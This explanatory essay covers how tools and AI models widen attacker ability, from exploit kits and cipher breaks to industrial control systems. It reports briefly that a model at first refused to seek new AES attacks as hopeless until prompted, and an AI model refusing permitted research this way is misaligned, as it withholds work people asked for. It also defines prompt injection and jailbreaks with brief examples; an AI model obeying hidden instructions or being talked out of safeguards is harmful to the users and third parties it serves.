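# Security when attackers need no skill: from cryptography and control systems to AI interfaces

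## What attacker skill means in a threat model

Computer security means keeping a system doing what its owner wants while other people try to make it do something else. Nobody can defend against every conceivable attacker, so defenders make assumptions about who is likely to attack and what they can do. One old assumption is that most people don't know how to attack. A lock that an expert could pick in a minute still protects a house, because few burglars are experts. A good deal of computer security has relied on the same assumption, which becomes less safe when tools, plain-language interfaces and AI models let people do things they never learned to do.

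A small medical clinic's threat model is its statement of who might attack, what they can do and what they want. It might include thieves who can reach the clinic over the internet and want patient records to sell. The clinic's attack surface is every point where an outsider can try to make its systems misbehave, such as the booking page, the staff inboxes and the wireless network. A vulnerability is a weakness at one of those points, such as a booking form that passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses the weakness to cause a breach, such as a short script that copies the patient list out through the form.

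AI adds four more terms. An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or sending messages. Prompt injection occurs when an AI system follows instructions hidden in material it reads. For example, if the clinic uses an agent to sort and answer its email, a stranger could send an email with a hidden line telling the agent to forward the whole inbox, and the agent might do so. A safeguard is any measure that stops an AI model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse to write ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). A jailbreak is input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a user might say the ransomware is a prop for a novel, and the model then writes it.

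### Skill and ability

What attackers can do includes both their skill, meaning what they know how to do, and their ability, meaning what they can get done, including with tools. Bruce Schneier's July 2026 essay, *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, argues that the two were the same for most of human history, that computers separated them, and that AI is now widening the gap faster than anything before it. In 1998 seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier thinks this was partly bravado, but the abilities they did have came from understanding the machines. "Script kiddies", the derisive name for people who run attack tools that others wrote, understood very little, and as the tools spread, the number of potential attackers grew. Schneier expects AI models to increase that number dramatically,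 since most current models can carry out attacks with little prompting, though they still do better when skilled people use them.

Any doctor knows how to poison someone without leaving a trace, and any bridge engineer knows where to put the explosives. Schneier argues that murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare because the long process of acquiring those skills also instils a moral code. People who have the ability without the skill haven't gone through that process, and they often belong to no professional community whose norms would bind them.

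This is plausible, but Schneier offers no figures for it, and readers commenting under the essay had another explanation. One of them, Winter, argued that becoming an established doctor takes more than a decade, that anyone with dangerous impulses has to suppress them the whole time, and that teachers tend to fail students they consider dangerous. On that account, training filters people more than it improves them, although Winter cited Harold Shipman, the British doctor who murdered his patients, as proof that the filter sometimes fails. The choice between the two explanations matters less for a threat model, because someone who gets the ability from a tool escapes both the moral education and the filter. A bigger problem is that hackers have never had to go through anything like medical school. The criminals who write attack tools for sale have plenty of skill, and whatever norms they learned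 while acquiring it didn't stop them.

Another commenter, Clive Robinson, objected that libraries already hold good advice on poisoning and that most people cannot put it into practice. This is a fair point, since information is only one part of ability. The objection is weaker for an AI agent inside a computer network, because the agent can carry out the steps as well as explain them.

Schneier does not expect AI companies' safeguards to hold in the long run. He expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision, to spread from person to person as the old hacking tools did. Developers cannot simply leave out the dangerous knowledge, because finding a flaw to repair it takes the same knowledge as finding it to attack. He overstates when he calls the smaller open models just as good as the frontier ones. The best of them trail by some months, but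 that lag only delays the outcome he predicts and does little to refute his argument.

### How scoring schemes count skill

Security evaluators have long put numbers on attacker skill. The most explicit scheme belongs to the Common Criteria, an international standard against which laboratories certify products. Its evaluation method, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), is also published as ISO/IEC 18045, and the two have the same content according to the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *CC Errata and Interpretation* (2024). An evaluator adds up points for five factors: the time an attack takes, the attacker's expertise, inside knowledge of the product, the access the attacker needs, and equipment. The total is the "attack potential" the attack requires, so a high total counts in the product's favor.

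Expertise has four grades. A layman, with no particular expertise, scores 0. A proficient person, who is familiar with how that type of product behaves, scores 3. An expert, who knows the underlying algorithms and protocols and the techniques for devising new attacks, scores 6. An attack that needs experts from strictly different fields scores 8.

In a hypothetical attack on an office router, an expert works from public documents for a month, finds a flaw and writes an elaborate program to exploit it. The expert then posts the program online, and a layman downloads and runs it the same afternoon.

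| Factor | Expert starting from nothing | Layman with the finished tool |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to one month: 4 | up to one day: 0 |
| Expertise | expert: 6 | layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | public: 0 | public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited access: 0 | unlimited access: 0 |
| Equipment | specialised (an extensive attack program): 4 | standard (an internet download): 0 |
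| Total | 14, "Moderate" | 0, "Basic" |

If the attack scores 14 points, the router passes the lowest three of the five levels of vulnerability assessment. If it scores 0, the same router fails all five. Removing only the six points for expertise, while keeping those for the month of work and the specialised program, leaves a total of 8. That is still "Basic", so the router still fails every level.

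The Common Criteria text notes that attackers with little expertise can usually make little use of equipment, except for attack tools that need little expertise and that their makers distribute freely. It also warns that the point values are "not mathematically proven", so the six-point difference between a layman and an expert is a convention among evaluators rather than a measurement.

It is less clear how to score a layman with an AI agent. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (Jeremy O'Donoghue, 2026), a set of slides by the chair of an industry group that advises laboratories on attacks, lists agentic AI as a "new topic" under the time it takes to find a vulnerability and build an exploit. The slides put standard equipment at under €10,000, so an ordinary AI subscription would count as standard equipment and score nothing. The evaluator would still have to decide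 how much expertise the subscription gives the layman, and the published point tables have no row for that.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security, scores skill in the opposite direction from Common Criteria. Its method estimates the likelihood of an attack by averaging eight factors, each scored up to 9, with higher scores meaning an attack is more likely. One factor is the skill of the group expected to attack, scored 1 for no technical skills, 6 for network and programming skills, and 9 for security penetration skills. Ease of exploit is a separate factor, which reaches 9 when automated tools are available. More skill means more risk under OWASP because its method rates how dangerous the expected attackers are, whereas Common Criteria evaluators rate how much an attack demands of the attacker.

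People often confuse how skilled the likely attackers are with how easy the exploit is. The archived OWASP wiki records an edit war about this from 2018 and 2019. A contributor called kxp43 described a one-click exploit that a baby could run and argued that it should get the highest skill score because nearly anyone could use it. Jameswartell replied that this belongs under ease of exploit. He argued that the skill factor describes the likely attackers, and that a system that attracts nation-state hackers is at greater risk than entertainment software with the same bug. OWASP's page now has a notice that people have debated the weighting for years and that the editors will accept no more changes to it.

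Jameswartell has the better reading of the definitions, but the choice matters less than the quarrel suggests because moving one of the eight factors from 1 to 9 raises the average by only one point. Both contributors accepted that people with no skill can be dangerous when the exploit is easy or automated tools are available, but the skill score does not account for tools. People with no technical skills still score 1 when they have a capable AI agent, although they may now manage what a group scoring 6 could. A careful scorer can record the difference under ease of exploit, one vulnerability at a time, but it would be simpler to rate what the group can do with its tools.

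The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives software flaws a severity score from 0 to 10. Its attack complexity metric, despite the name, measures the target's defences rather than the attacker's skill. Under *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), the specification from FIRST, the nonprofit that owns CVSS, complexity is high only if the attacker must get around a built-in defence, such as the random placement of data in memory, or must first obtain a secret specific to the target. The metric leaves out how long an attack takes and how many attempts it needs. An exploit that works every time rates low "independent of the attacker's knowledge or capabilities". Analysts also assume the attacker knows the flaw perfectly, and they need not consider how anyone found it.

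The definition of attack complexity has changed. *Attack Complexity*, a reference page from CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of software flaws, lists earlier versions based on special access conditions, such as a narrow window of time, or on conditions beyond the attacker's control. None of them measured the attacker's knowledge, so a CVSS base score needs no correction when attackers stop needing skill, but it also doesn't show that this has happened. The closest indicator is in a separate group of threat metrics, which FIRST lets users apply to lower the score of a flaw that nobody has exploited and that has no public exploit code.

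Behind all these schemes is a rule of thumb that security textbooks usually write as

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Impact

where threat is the chance that someone tries, vulnerability the chance that the attempt succeeds, and impact the damage if it does. (OWASP merges the first two into likelihood.) If the clinic faces a 20% chance of an attempt in a year, half of such attempts succeed, and a breach costs €100,000, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.5 × €100,000 = €10,000 a year. Skill affects both of the probabilities, because it limits who tries and how often they get in. Suppose the attack becomes easy, the chance of an attempt rises to 60% and the success rate to 75%. The expected loss is then €45,000, four and a half times as much, with the clinic's records worth exactly what they were before.

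The threat term is usually the least certain number. Common Criteria evaluators, for example, are told that it is difficult to derive the probability of an attack from an attacker's motivation, except at the extremes. The number of attackers hardly matters when everybody runs the same tool against the same system, because, as an anonymous reader of Schneier argued, defences that keep out one script kiddie keep out all of them. The number matters more when the attempts differ, or when the targets are thousands of organisations, some of which will not have installed the fix. Working out how fast the total risk then grows requires a separate calculation.

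### Three ways to attack without skill

An attacker may need no skill because someone has packaged the attack as a tool, because the target accepts attacks in ordinary language, or because an AI supplies the skill. These conditions often occur together, but they call for different defences.

Packaging is the oldest route to ability. The term "script kiddie" dates from 1988, and by 2006 criminals were selling complete exploit kits, among them WebAttacker and MPack. Kits run largely unattended. When a victim opens an infected web page, the page redirects the browser to the kit, which checks the victim's software for weaknesses, picks a matching exploit and installs the customer's chosen malicious program. The customer needs money but very little knowledge. A later kit, Blackhole, was for sale or rent from 2010, and its use fell sharply after police arrested its makers in late 2013. Its decline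 suggests that packaging is vulnerable because a kit depends on a few skilled people whom the police can find. A kit also contains only the exploits its makers put into it, so it becomes less effective as people update their software.

An attacker has to learn the exact input formats that ordinary software accepts, but a chatbot accepts English. *Securing Educational LLMs* (Zahid, Sewwandi et al., 2025) reviews research on attacks against large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and sorts fifty attacks by sophistication. An attack ranks as low if it takes a single step, such as one malicious prompt, or little expertise, or no inside knowledge of the model. Attacks that need several steps but no special techniques rank as medium. Attacks that need specialised methods or deep knowledge of the model rank as high, such as altering an image in ways people can't see so that the model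 misreads it. So a system that accepts plain language is still open to attacks that take expertise. The low grade is rather broad, since an attack that needs no inside knowledge may still have taken a clever person weeks to think of.

When an AI supplies the competence, the attacker states a goal and the model works out the steps. Unlike a kit, which has a fixed list of exploits, an agent can adjust to a target that nobody prepared for. The gap between an attacker's skill and ability is widest in this case, and the AI company Anthropic has found that a user's technical skill is a poor predictor of risk. Attackers can also easily combine this kind of help with plain-language attacks. Someone who talks a model out of its safeguards in ordinary English can then use its technical competence against a third party.

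### Discovery cost and reuse cost

Whether an attack needs skill depends on whether the attacker is discovering it or reusing it. Discovery effort is the time, money and expertise needed to find a working attack for the first time. Reuse effort is what another attacker needs to repeat it. The hypothetical router attack scored 14 points for discovery effort and 0 for reuse effort.

European smartcard certification already scores creating an attack separately from repeating it. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), draft guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, calls these stages "identification" and "exploitation". Identification covers creating and demonstrating the attack, and ends with a script that describes each step. For exploitation, evaluators assume that a different attacker follows the script on another card. Time counts for more in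 this second stage, where work lasting between a week and a month earns 6 points instead of 3. ENISA's reason is that people who rely on certificates need to know how much effort an attack takes "once a script is published on the Internet". If every card holds the same master key and the first attacker extracts it, exploitation earns no points.

But the evaluators then add the two scores together. On O'Donoghue's scales, the largest identification scores for time, expertise, inside knowledge, access to samples and equipment come to 6 + 7 + 9 + 3 + 7 = 32, and 31 is enough for the highest resistance rating. In principle, a card could earn that rating against an attack that anyone could repeat at no cost. O'Donoghue prefers to look at how an attack scales. If each device has its own key, extracting one key breaks only that device, unless the attacker also finds an easy way to recover the other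 keys.

The ease of reusing an attack does harm only if other attackers can obtain it. ENISA treats full sharing between the first attacker and later ones as a worst case, and notes that rival criminal organisations may not want to share. When an attack is kept secret for profit, very few attackers can reuse it, however easy it is to repeat.

Exploit kits reduced the skill needed to reuse an attack, but someone skilled still had to find each flaw. A plain-language jailbreak can take little skill to find or reuse, since a persistent user may discover one by trial and error and others can paste it. AI agents directly reduce the skill needed to find new attacks, which is a harder change for defenders to handle. One software update can protect everyone who installs it from a tool that thousands of people copy, but it does much less when each of those people can have a new attack made.

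## Cryptography, where the attacker is assumed to know the system

Cryptographers have planned for well-informed attackers since the nineteenth century, so a cipher's security is not meant to depend on how few people understand it. A cipher scrambles a message with the help of a key, a secret shared by the people communicating. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born language teacher in Paris, listed six requirements for military ciphers. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, was that the system must not need to be secret and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Only the key has to stay secret, and an army can change a key much faster than it can replace a system.

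Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, also assumed in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) that the enemy knows the system. He called this assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, but realistic in the long run, since someone will eventually find out how the system works.

Modern definitions go further and limit the attacker only by computing power. Roughly, a scheme with an n-bit key is secure if every attack whose running time grows no faster than some power of n has a chance of success that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on. "Every attack" includes those that nobody has thought of yet, so the definition doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. As *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) points out, these definitions already cover attackers who use AI. Cryptographers can usually prove a scheme secure only by assuming that some mathematical problem is hard, but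 the makers of AI safeguards don't have even a conditional proof.

### Why a billion attackers barely matter

Suppose that a billion people each test 10¹² keys a second for a year, and that no two of them ever test the same key. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so together they test

10⁹ × 10¹² × 3.16 × 10⁷ ≈ 3.16 × 10²⁸ keys.

A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.40 × 10³⁸ possible values. If a billion attackers together tried 3.16 × 10²⁸ of them, their chance of finding a given key would be about 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹, or one in 11 billion. If all eight billion people on Earth guessed at the same rate, the chance would rise to about one in 1.3 billion, and adding three bits to the key would cancel the increase.

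Key length makes the difference. The Data Encryption Standard, which the US government adopted in 1977, had a 56-bit key, and one of those billion people could try every possible value in 20 hours. The calculation also assumes that the key is random. If it comes from a password among the million most common, the same person could find it in a millionth of a second.

### Where cryptography does depend on experts

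All this assumes that attackers can do no better than try every key. Nobody has proved that for the ciphers in everyday use. People trust the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher of its kind, because cryptanalysts, specialists who try to break ciphers, have worked on it for more than twenty years without finding a practical shortcut. There are few cryptanalysts, and they cannot study every design equally closely.

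Cryptographers sometimes miss a flaw for years. SIKE had passed the early rounds of a contest run by NIST, the US standards institute, to find encryption schemes that would survive quantum computers. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* recounts how, in 2022, researchers published an attack that broke SIKE in an hour on a standard PC. SIKE had been safe only because nobody had thought of the attack, and once it was public, anyone with the code could use it. Finding an attack can therefore require very scarce expertise even when reusing it takes almost no effort.

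Mistakes in using ciphers are much more common than breaks in the ciphers themselves. In *Why Does Cryptographic Software Fail?* (2014), David Lazar and colleagues examined 269 publicly reported cryptographic vulnerabilities. They traced 17% to cryptographic libraries, the shared code that carries out encryption, and 83% to applications that used those libraries wrongly. One of the worst library errors came from Debian, a version of the Linux operating system. In 2006 a maintainer removed some code that seemed to be causing warnings, which eliminated nearly all the randomness that went into new keys. Each type and size of key then had only about 33,000 possibilities on a given kind of machine. After the mistake was disclosed in May 2008, researchers quickly generated the weak keys and posted them online, so an attacker only had to try each key on a list.

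### MIFARE Classic, a cipher that relied on secrecy

Some companies ignored Kerckhoffs's principle. MIFARE Classic, a contactless card chip introduced in 1994 and later sold by the Dutch company NXP, used a cipher called Crypto1 that was a trade secret. Transport operators used the chip for London's Oyster card and the Dutch OV-chipkaart, and by 2008 about 200 million MIFARE Classic cards were in use.

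In December 2007 Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz told a hacker conference in Berlin how they had recovered much of the chip's design. They had ground the chip down layer by layer, photographed the circuits through a microscope and worked out the logic from the pictures. The design was poor, with a key of only 48 bits and a random-number generator that could produce just 65,536 different values. A team at Radboud University in Nijmegen reconstructed the whole cipher by studying how cards and readers communicate. Its attack recovered a secret key in under a second on an ordinary computer, after one or two exchanges with a genuine reader. NXP asked a court in Arnhem to stop the team from publishing, and in July 2008 the judge refused.

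Keeping the cipher secret did hinder attackers for 13 years, because they needed laboratory equipment and unusual patience just to learn what it was. But secrecy also kept it from cryptanalysts who would have immediately recognized that a 48-bit key was too short, and by the time they saw it, the operators had millions of cards to replace. Attacks then stopped requiring skill, too. In January 2011 the Dutch journalist Brenno de Winter travelled on cards whose balance he had changed with a cheap reader and free software.

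### Old ciphers and new ones in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, people with no training in codebreaking began solving ciphers that specialists had failed to solve. Carter Church, an engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter written in code on Napoleon's orders. The decoding took six hours, according to an AFP story in The Straits Times, *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

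This is a real case of ability without skill, but we can infer little from it about modern ciphers. A simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, has 26! ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, about as many as an 88-bit key and far more than the Data Encryption Standard. People can still solve it with a pencil, because a partly correct key produces partly readable text and the solver can improve the key one letter at a time. The ciphers of Napoleon's day mostly replaced letters, syllables and words with numbers, which makes them harder to solve but doesn't remove that weakness. With AES, a key that is wrong in only one of its 128 bits produces what looks like random noise, so an attacker who has a nearly correct key gets no hint of how to improve it.

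Solving historical ciphers therefore involves a lot of searching and testing, which Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, thinks AI does well. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, the historian Benjamin Breen (2026) asks above all whether a solution can be clearly proved or disproved. Solutions to very short messages may fail that test. Shannon estimated that a substitution cipher needs roughly 30 letters before only one reading makes sense, and more complicated systems need more. Schneier was writing about a two-line cipher from 1653 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was said to have solved in 44 minutes. Within hours, a reader had posted a link to a refutation.

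Anthropic's work on modern ciphers is better evidence that AI can replace scarce expertise. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, another candidate in NIST's contest, which had come through two years of expert review. The model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The person supervising it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, the grid-like mathematical structures behind HAWK, and mostly gave project-management advice.

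One idea cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, which helped an attacker as much as having about 67 million (2²⁶) times more computing power. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but the scheme would need keys twice as long to be as secure as before. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme, according to Birch (2026) in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*.

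The same model also made the best attack on a weakened form of AES, with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10, 200 to 800 times faster. Even the improved attack can't be carried out in practice, because it requires the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing. At first the model would not look for anything new, on the grounds that the problem was hopeless, and a researcher had to keep prompting it to aim higher. Anthropic's researchers, who were not cryptographers, then spent nearly a month convincing themselves that the result was right. Criminals could skip some of that work with an attack that can be run from start to finish, like the one on HAWK, because they could run it and see whether it works.

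### What Google DeepMind found about RSA

RSA is an older scheme that protects much of the web. Its public key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who can factor that product can work out the private key. Computers also use RSA for digital signatures, which show, for example, that a software update came from its maker. On 6 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents had found two ways to reduce the resources needed to attack 1024-bit RSA.

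The first concerns forging a signature without the private key. The attacker needs a signing device that will accept about four billion chosen inputs, and uses the answers to compute a signature the device never made. Many standards add fixed data, called padding, to a message before signing it, and experts knew that this made forgery harder. DeepMind found that padding no longer helps once the attacker controls about half of the block being signed.

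The agents tested the method on a key that another group had attacked in September. Antipov (2026) compares the two experiments in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*.

| | Other group, September | DeepMind's agents, November |
|---|---|---|
| Computing work | 1,380 core-years | 391 core-years |
| Duration | five months | under four days |
| Signing device | real hardware module | software simulation |

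A core-year is one processor core running for a year. Assuming a price of two cents per core-hour, the cost would have fallen from about $240,000 to $70,000. The agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code and fixed the errors without anyone debugging by hand. Antipov attributes the saving mainly to better code and organisation, not to a new way of breaking RSA. The method fails against any device that computes the digest (a short fingerprint of the message) itself instead of accepting one from outside.

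DeepMind's second finding is a way to share preparatory work when factoring many keys of the same length. Each additional 1024-bit key would take about one-thirtieth of the computation that earlier methods of this kind need. That estimate comes from a mathematical model, as nobody has implemented the algorithm yet.

Neither finding gave beginners a practical attack on RSA. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026) reports that DeepMind's researchers worked with Nadia Heninger and Emmanuel Thomé, who were both on the team that set the factoring record in 2020. The agents had up to 300,000 processor cores. The work does show that AI can do in days the engineering that used to take a strong team months. Eisele's *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026) describes a similar case from September, when Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to adapt existing software and set a record by factoring an 896-bit RSA number.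 The factoring took ten days and about 30 years' worth of graphics processor time. Weis is a trained cryptographer, so here too AI helped an expert work faster.

Current websites generally use keys of 2048 bits or more, and *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) confirms that these remain secure. NIST rates a 1024-bit key at about 80 bits of strength and a 2048-bit key at 112. The larger key takes about four billion (2³²) times as much work to break, so a thirtyfold saving makes little difference. The main danger is to organisations that never replaced old equipment.

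### Fewer secrets left for experts to find

By late November, rumours were circulating that an AI company had broken 2048-bit RSA, and Germany's cybersecurity agency said it was examining the claim. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Anthropic did publish a new attack on the kind of lattices behind NIST's new standards, but it needs a large quantum computer. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of outside cryptographers, estimates that attacking even the smallest standard versions this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than the best earlier attacks need.

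On 2 December, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). It was unclear whether this referred to Anthropic's work. The agencies urged a faster move to quantum-resistant schemes.

A shortcut that somebody finds with AI and everyone else can copy is a greater worry for cryptography than attacks by millions of novices. But people can also use the same models to examine a design before anyone depends on it. CIRG asks AI companies to report which systems resisted their models and how much effort they spent, because a serious attack that fails is evidence that a system is strong. For example, Anthropic found no improved attack on less structured lattices, which CIRG counts in the lattices' favor. Such testing could give people better grounds for trusting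 ciphers than they had when they relied on a few overworked specialists. It doesn't protect data that someone has already intercepted and stored in the hope of decrypting it later.

### Firesheep

Good ciphers don't protect users if websites don't use them. In 2010, many large websites encrypted the login page but nothing else. After a login, a site gives the browser a cookie, a string of characters that identifies the user, and the browser sends it back with every request. On an open Wi-Fi network, anyone nearby could copy the cookie and enter the account without the password.

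Security researchers had known this for years. Robert Graham demonstrated tools for it at the Black Hat conference in 2007, and Mike Perry presented another in 2008. But using them took some knowledge of networks, and most sites changed nothing. Sites often gave expense as an excuse, but by 2010 it was a weak one. In June of that year, Adam Langley, a Google engineer, wrote that encrypting all of Gmail had added less than 1% to its servers' processor load.

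On 24 October 2010, Eric Butler, a freelance developer from Seattle, and Ian Gallagher released Firesheep, a free add-on for the Firefox browser, at the ToorCon conference in San Diego. Its sidebar showed the names and photos of people on the same network who were logged in to any of 26 services, including Facebook and Twitter. Double-clicking a person opened their account. Butler said he wanted to force websites to protect their users.

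TechCrunch reported 104,000 downloads of Firesheep in about the first 24 hours. In February 2011 Kate Murphy wrote in the *New York Times* that more than a million people had downloaded it in three months. She was one of them, and she made no claim to be good with computers. Many of these people were surely just curious, so the downloads show how many people could now try an attack that had recently taken some skill, not how many accounts they hijacked.

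Large sites then began to offer HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, for the whole session. Most made it an option first and the default later:

| Service | Option | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | July 2008 | January 2010 |
| Facebook | January 2011 | November 2012 in North America, July 2013 everywhere |
| Twitter | March 2011 | February 2012 |
| Yahoo Mail | January 2013 | January 2014 |

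Firesheep was not the only reason websites adopted full encryption. Facebook introduced its option three months after Firesheep's release and recommended it to people who used the internet in coffee shops, airports and libraries, where Firesheep worked best. But that same month Facebook was responding to an attack in Tunisia, where someone with control over the country's internet connections had been stealing users' passwords. Microsoft added full encryption to Hotmail 16 days after Firesheep appeared, but it had promised the feature that May. Gmail had switched before Firesheep existed. Yahoo took more than three years to make encryption the default, and by then Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance had given it another reason.

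Firesheep probably led Facebook and Twitter to offer their HTTPS options some months earlier than they otherwise would have. The case for crediting it with encryption by default across the web is much weaker. At the end of 2015, five years after its release, fewer than 40% of page loads used HTTPS. The share passed half in early 2017, after the nonprofit Let's Encrypt began giving away the certificates that sites need and browser makers began pressing sites to switch. Where Firesheep did speed up adoption, it had the unusual advantage that the remedy already existed, cost little and needed only the website's owner to turn it on.

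## Industrial control systems, where isolation and obscurity stood in for security

Water plants, factories and power stations often use equipment with a weakness as basic as the one Firesheep exposed, but their owners have no ready-made fix they can switch on.

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small, rugged computer that controls machinery. Many times a second, it reads its sensors, runs a short program and switches motors and valves accordingly. The controller at a water tower, for example, might start a pump when the water falls below three metres and stop it at six. Staff can see the level and change both limits on a screen called a human-machine interface. A SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system collects readings from many controllers, sometimes spread over hundreds of kilometres, and lets a few people in a control room send commands back. Engineers call all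 of this operational technology (OT) to distinguish it from office IT.

Many controllers execute any command that arrives in the right format. Modbus, a protocol that the American company Modicon published in 1979, is still widely used. A Modbus message contains a device address, a number for the operation, some data and a checksum that catches transmission errors. It has no field for a password or signature, so a controller cannot verify who sent the command.

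Modbus, a protocol for industrial controllers introduced in 1979, does not check who sent a command. This made sense at the time because messages travelled along a cable inside the plant, and anyone who could send one was already in the building and could have pressed the stop button. Controllers had little computing power to spare for cryptography, and operators worried more about getting locked out in an emergency than about impostors. Manufacturers later adapted the same messages to ordinary computer networks without adding a check on the sender. A secure version of Modbus came out in 2018, but many older controllers cannot run it. In January 2024, attackers sent Modbus commands to heating controllers in Lviv, Ukraine, and more than 600 apartment buildings lost their heating for about two days in freezing weather.

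### The old reasoning and Stuxnet

For a long time, owners of industrial control systems saw little reason to worry because their equipment had no connection to the outside world, few people knew its protocols, and an attacker who got in would still need to understand the engineering. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) makes a similar argument, that the expertise and effort required often discouraged hackers, which was fairly accurate for most of them. But the protocols were obscure rather than secret, since anyone could get the manuals, and they often had no secret key, which Kerckhoffs argued a system's security should depend on.

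Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in June 2010, shows how much an expert attack required. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where Siemens controllers with no internet connection ran thousands of centrifuges. Stuxnet could spread on USB sticks, used four Windows flaws that had no fix, and carried digital signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies. When it reached a controller, it acted only if it found a particular arrangement of equipment. At Natanz it sped the centrifuges up far beyond their normal rate and weeks later slowed them almost to a stop, while feeding the operators normal readings.

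The security company Symantec estimated that five to ten core developers worked on Stuxnet for about six months, not counting testers and managers. According to the *New York Times*, the United States and Israel were behind it and had tested it on real centrifuges of the same type. Iran appears to have replaced about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Under the Common Criteria, the attack would get the top grade for expertise because it required specialists in Windows, Siemens controllers and uranium enrichment.

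Reusing the attack was difficult, too. Stuxnet infected about 100,000 computers worldwide but is known to have damaged machinery at only one site. Its destructive part worked only on a plant built like Natanz, whereas an exploit for an office router works on every router with the same flaw. Criminals did copy one of Stuxnet's Windows exploits, which didn't depend on the plant's equipment.

### How the protections weakened

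Stuxnet proved that a state could get into an isolated control system. By then many owners had given up isolation, mostly for sensible reasons. A utility that can check a remote pumping station from the office doesn't have to send a van, and an equipment manufacturer can fix a fault sooner by logging in than by flying out an engineer. Large companies linked their plants to their office networks, while small ones often attached a controller to a mobile modem.

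Shodan, a search engine that John Matherly launched in 2009, made these connections easy to find. It contacts addresses across the internet, records what each device sends back and lets people search the results. Many controllers reply with their manufacturer and model. In January 2012 Eireann Leverett, then a student at Cambridge, presented 10,358 industrial devices he had found in about two years of Shodan data. Only 17% of them prompted for authorisation before allowing a connection. He could not always tell whether a device was running a real plant or was a demonstration unit.

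An attacker who found a controller on Shodan still had to know how to communicate with it. That became easier the same month, when a team organised by Dale Peterson's security firm, Digital Bond, presented Project Basecamp at a conference in Miami. The team had tested six widely used controllers and found hidden accounts that manufacturers had built in, and controllers that would accept a new program from anyone. The researchers then published some of their attacks as modules for Metasploit, a free program that lets security testers run ready-made exploits, so an attacker could use them without learning the protocol.

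Peterson said he hoped for a "Firesheep moment" in industrial control. He got plenty of attention, but no quick remedy followed. Most plant owners would have had to buy new controllers, and few better ones were available in 2012.

### Attacks that took little skill

On 25 November 2023, an alarm went off at the Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa, near Pittsburgh. A controller that regulated water pressure for two townships had shut down, and attackers had left a message on its screen declaring Israeli-made equipment a legal target. They called themselves CyberAv3ngers, and US agencies tied them to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The group had picked controllers from the Israeli company Unitronics that owners had connected to the internet with the factory password or no password. Staff at Aliquippa switched to manual operation, and nobody lost water.

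US agencies later counted at least 75 compromised devices in the same campaign, including at least 34 in the United States. A small water scheme in County Mayo, Ireland, was hit harder than Aliquippa, and about 180 households had no water for two days. A government-backed group presumably had more skill than this attack needed, so the campaign is better evidence of how weak the controllers were than of how capable the attackers were.

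The groups in the FBI's *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* seem to know very little. The FBI and its partner agencies think Russian military intelligence helped create Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, the oldest of the groups that attack control systems, in 2022. At first it mostly knocked websites offline by flooding them with traffic. In late 2023 it moved on to control systems and claimed intrusions at a European wastewater plant and two American dairy farms. Its administrators grew unhappy with their funding and helped found another group, Z-Pentest, in September 2024. Z-Pentest then worked with Sector16, which formed in January 2025 and which the agencies describe as a novice group.

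These groups look for control screens that owners have made reachable through remote-viewing software, and they get in with a default or weak password, or with none. They then have the same controls as the operator, and use them to change limits, clear alarms or lock the staff out. They post a video of the intrusion, sometimes naming the wrong victim. The agencies concluded that the attackers often misunderstand the processes they are trying to disrupt and cannot predict what their changes will do.

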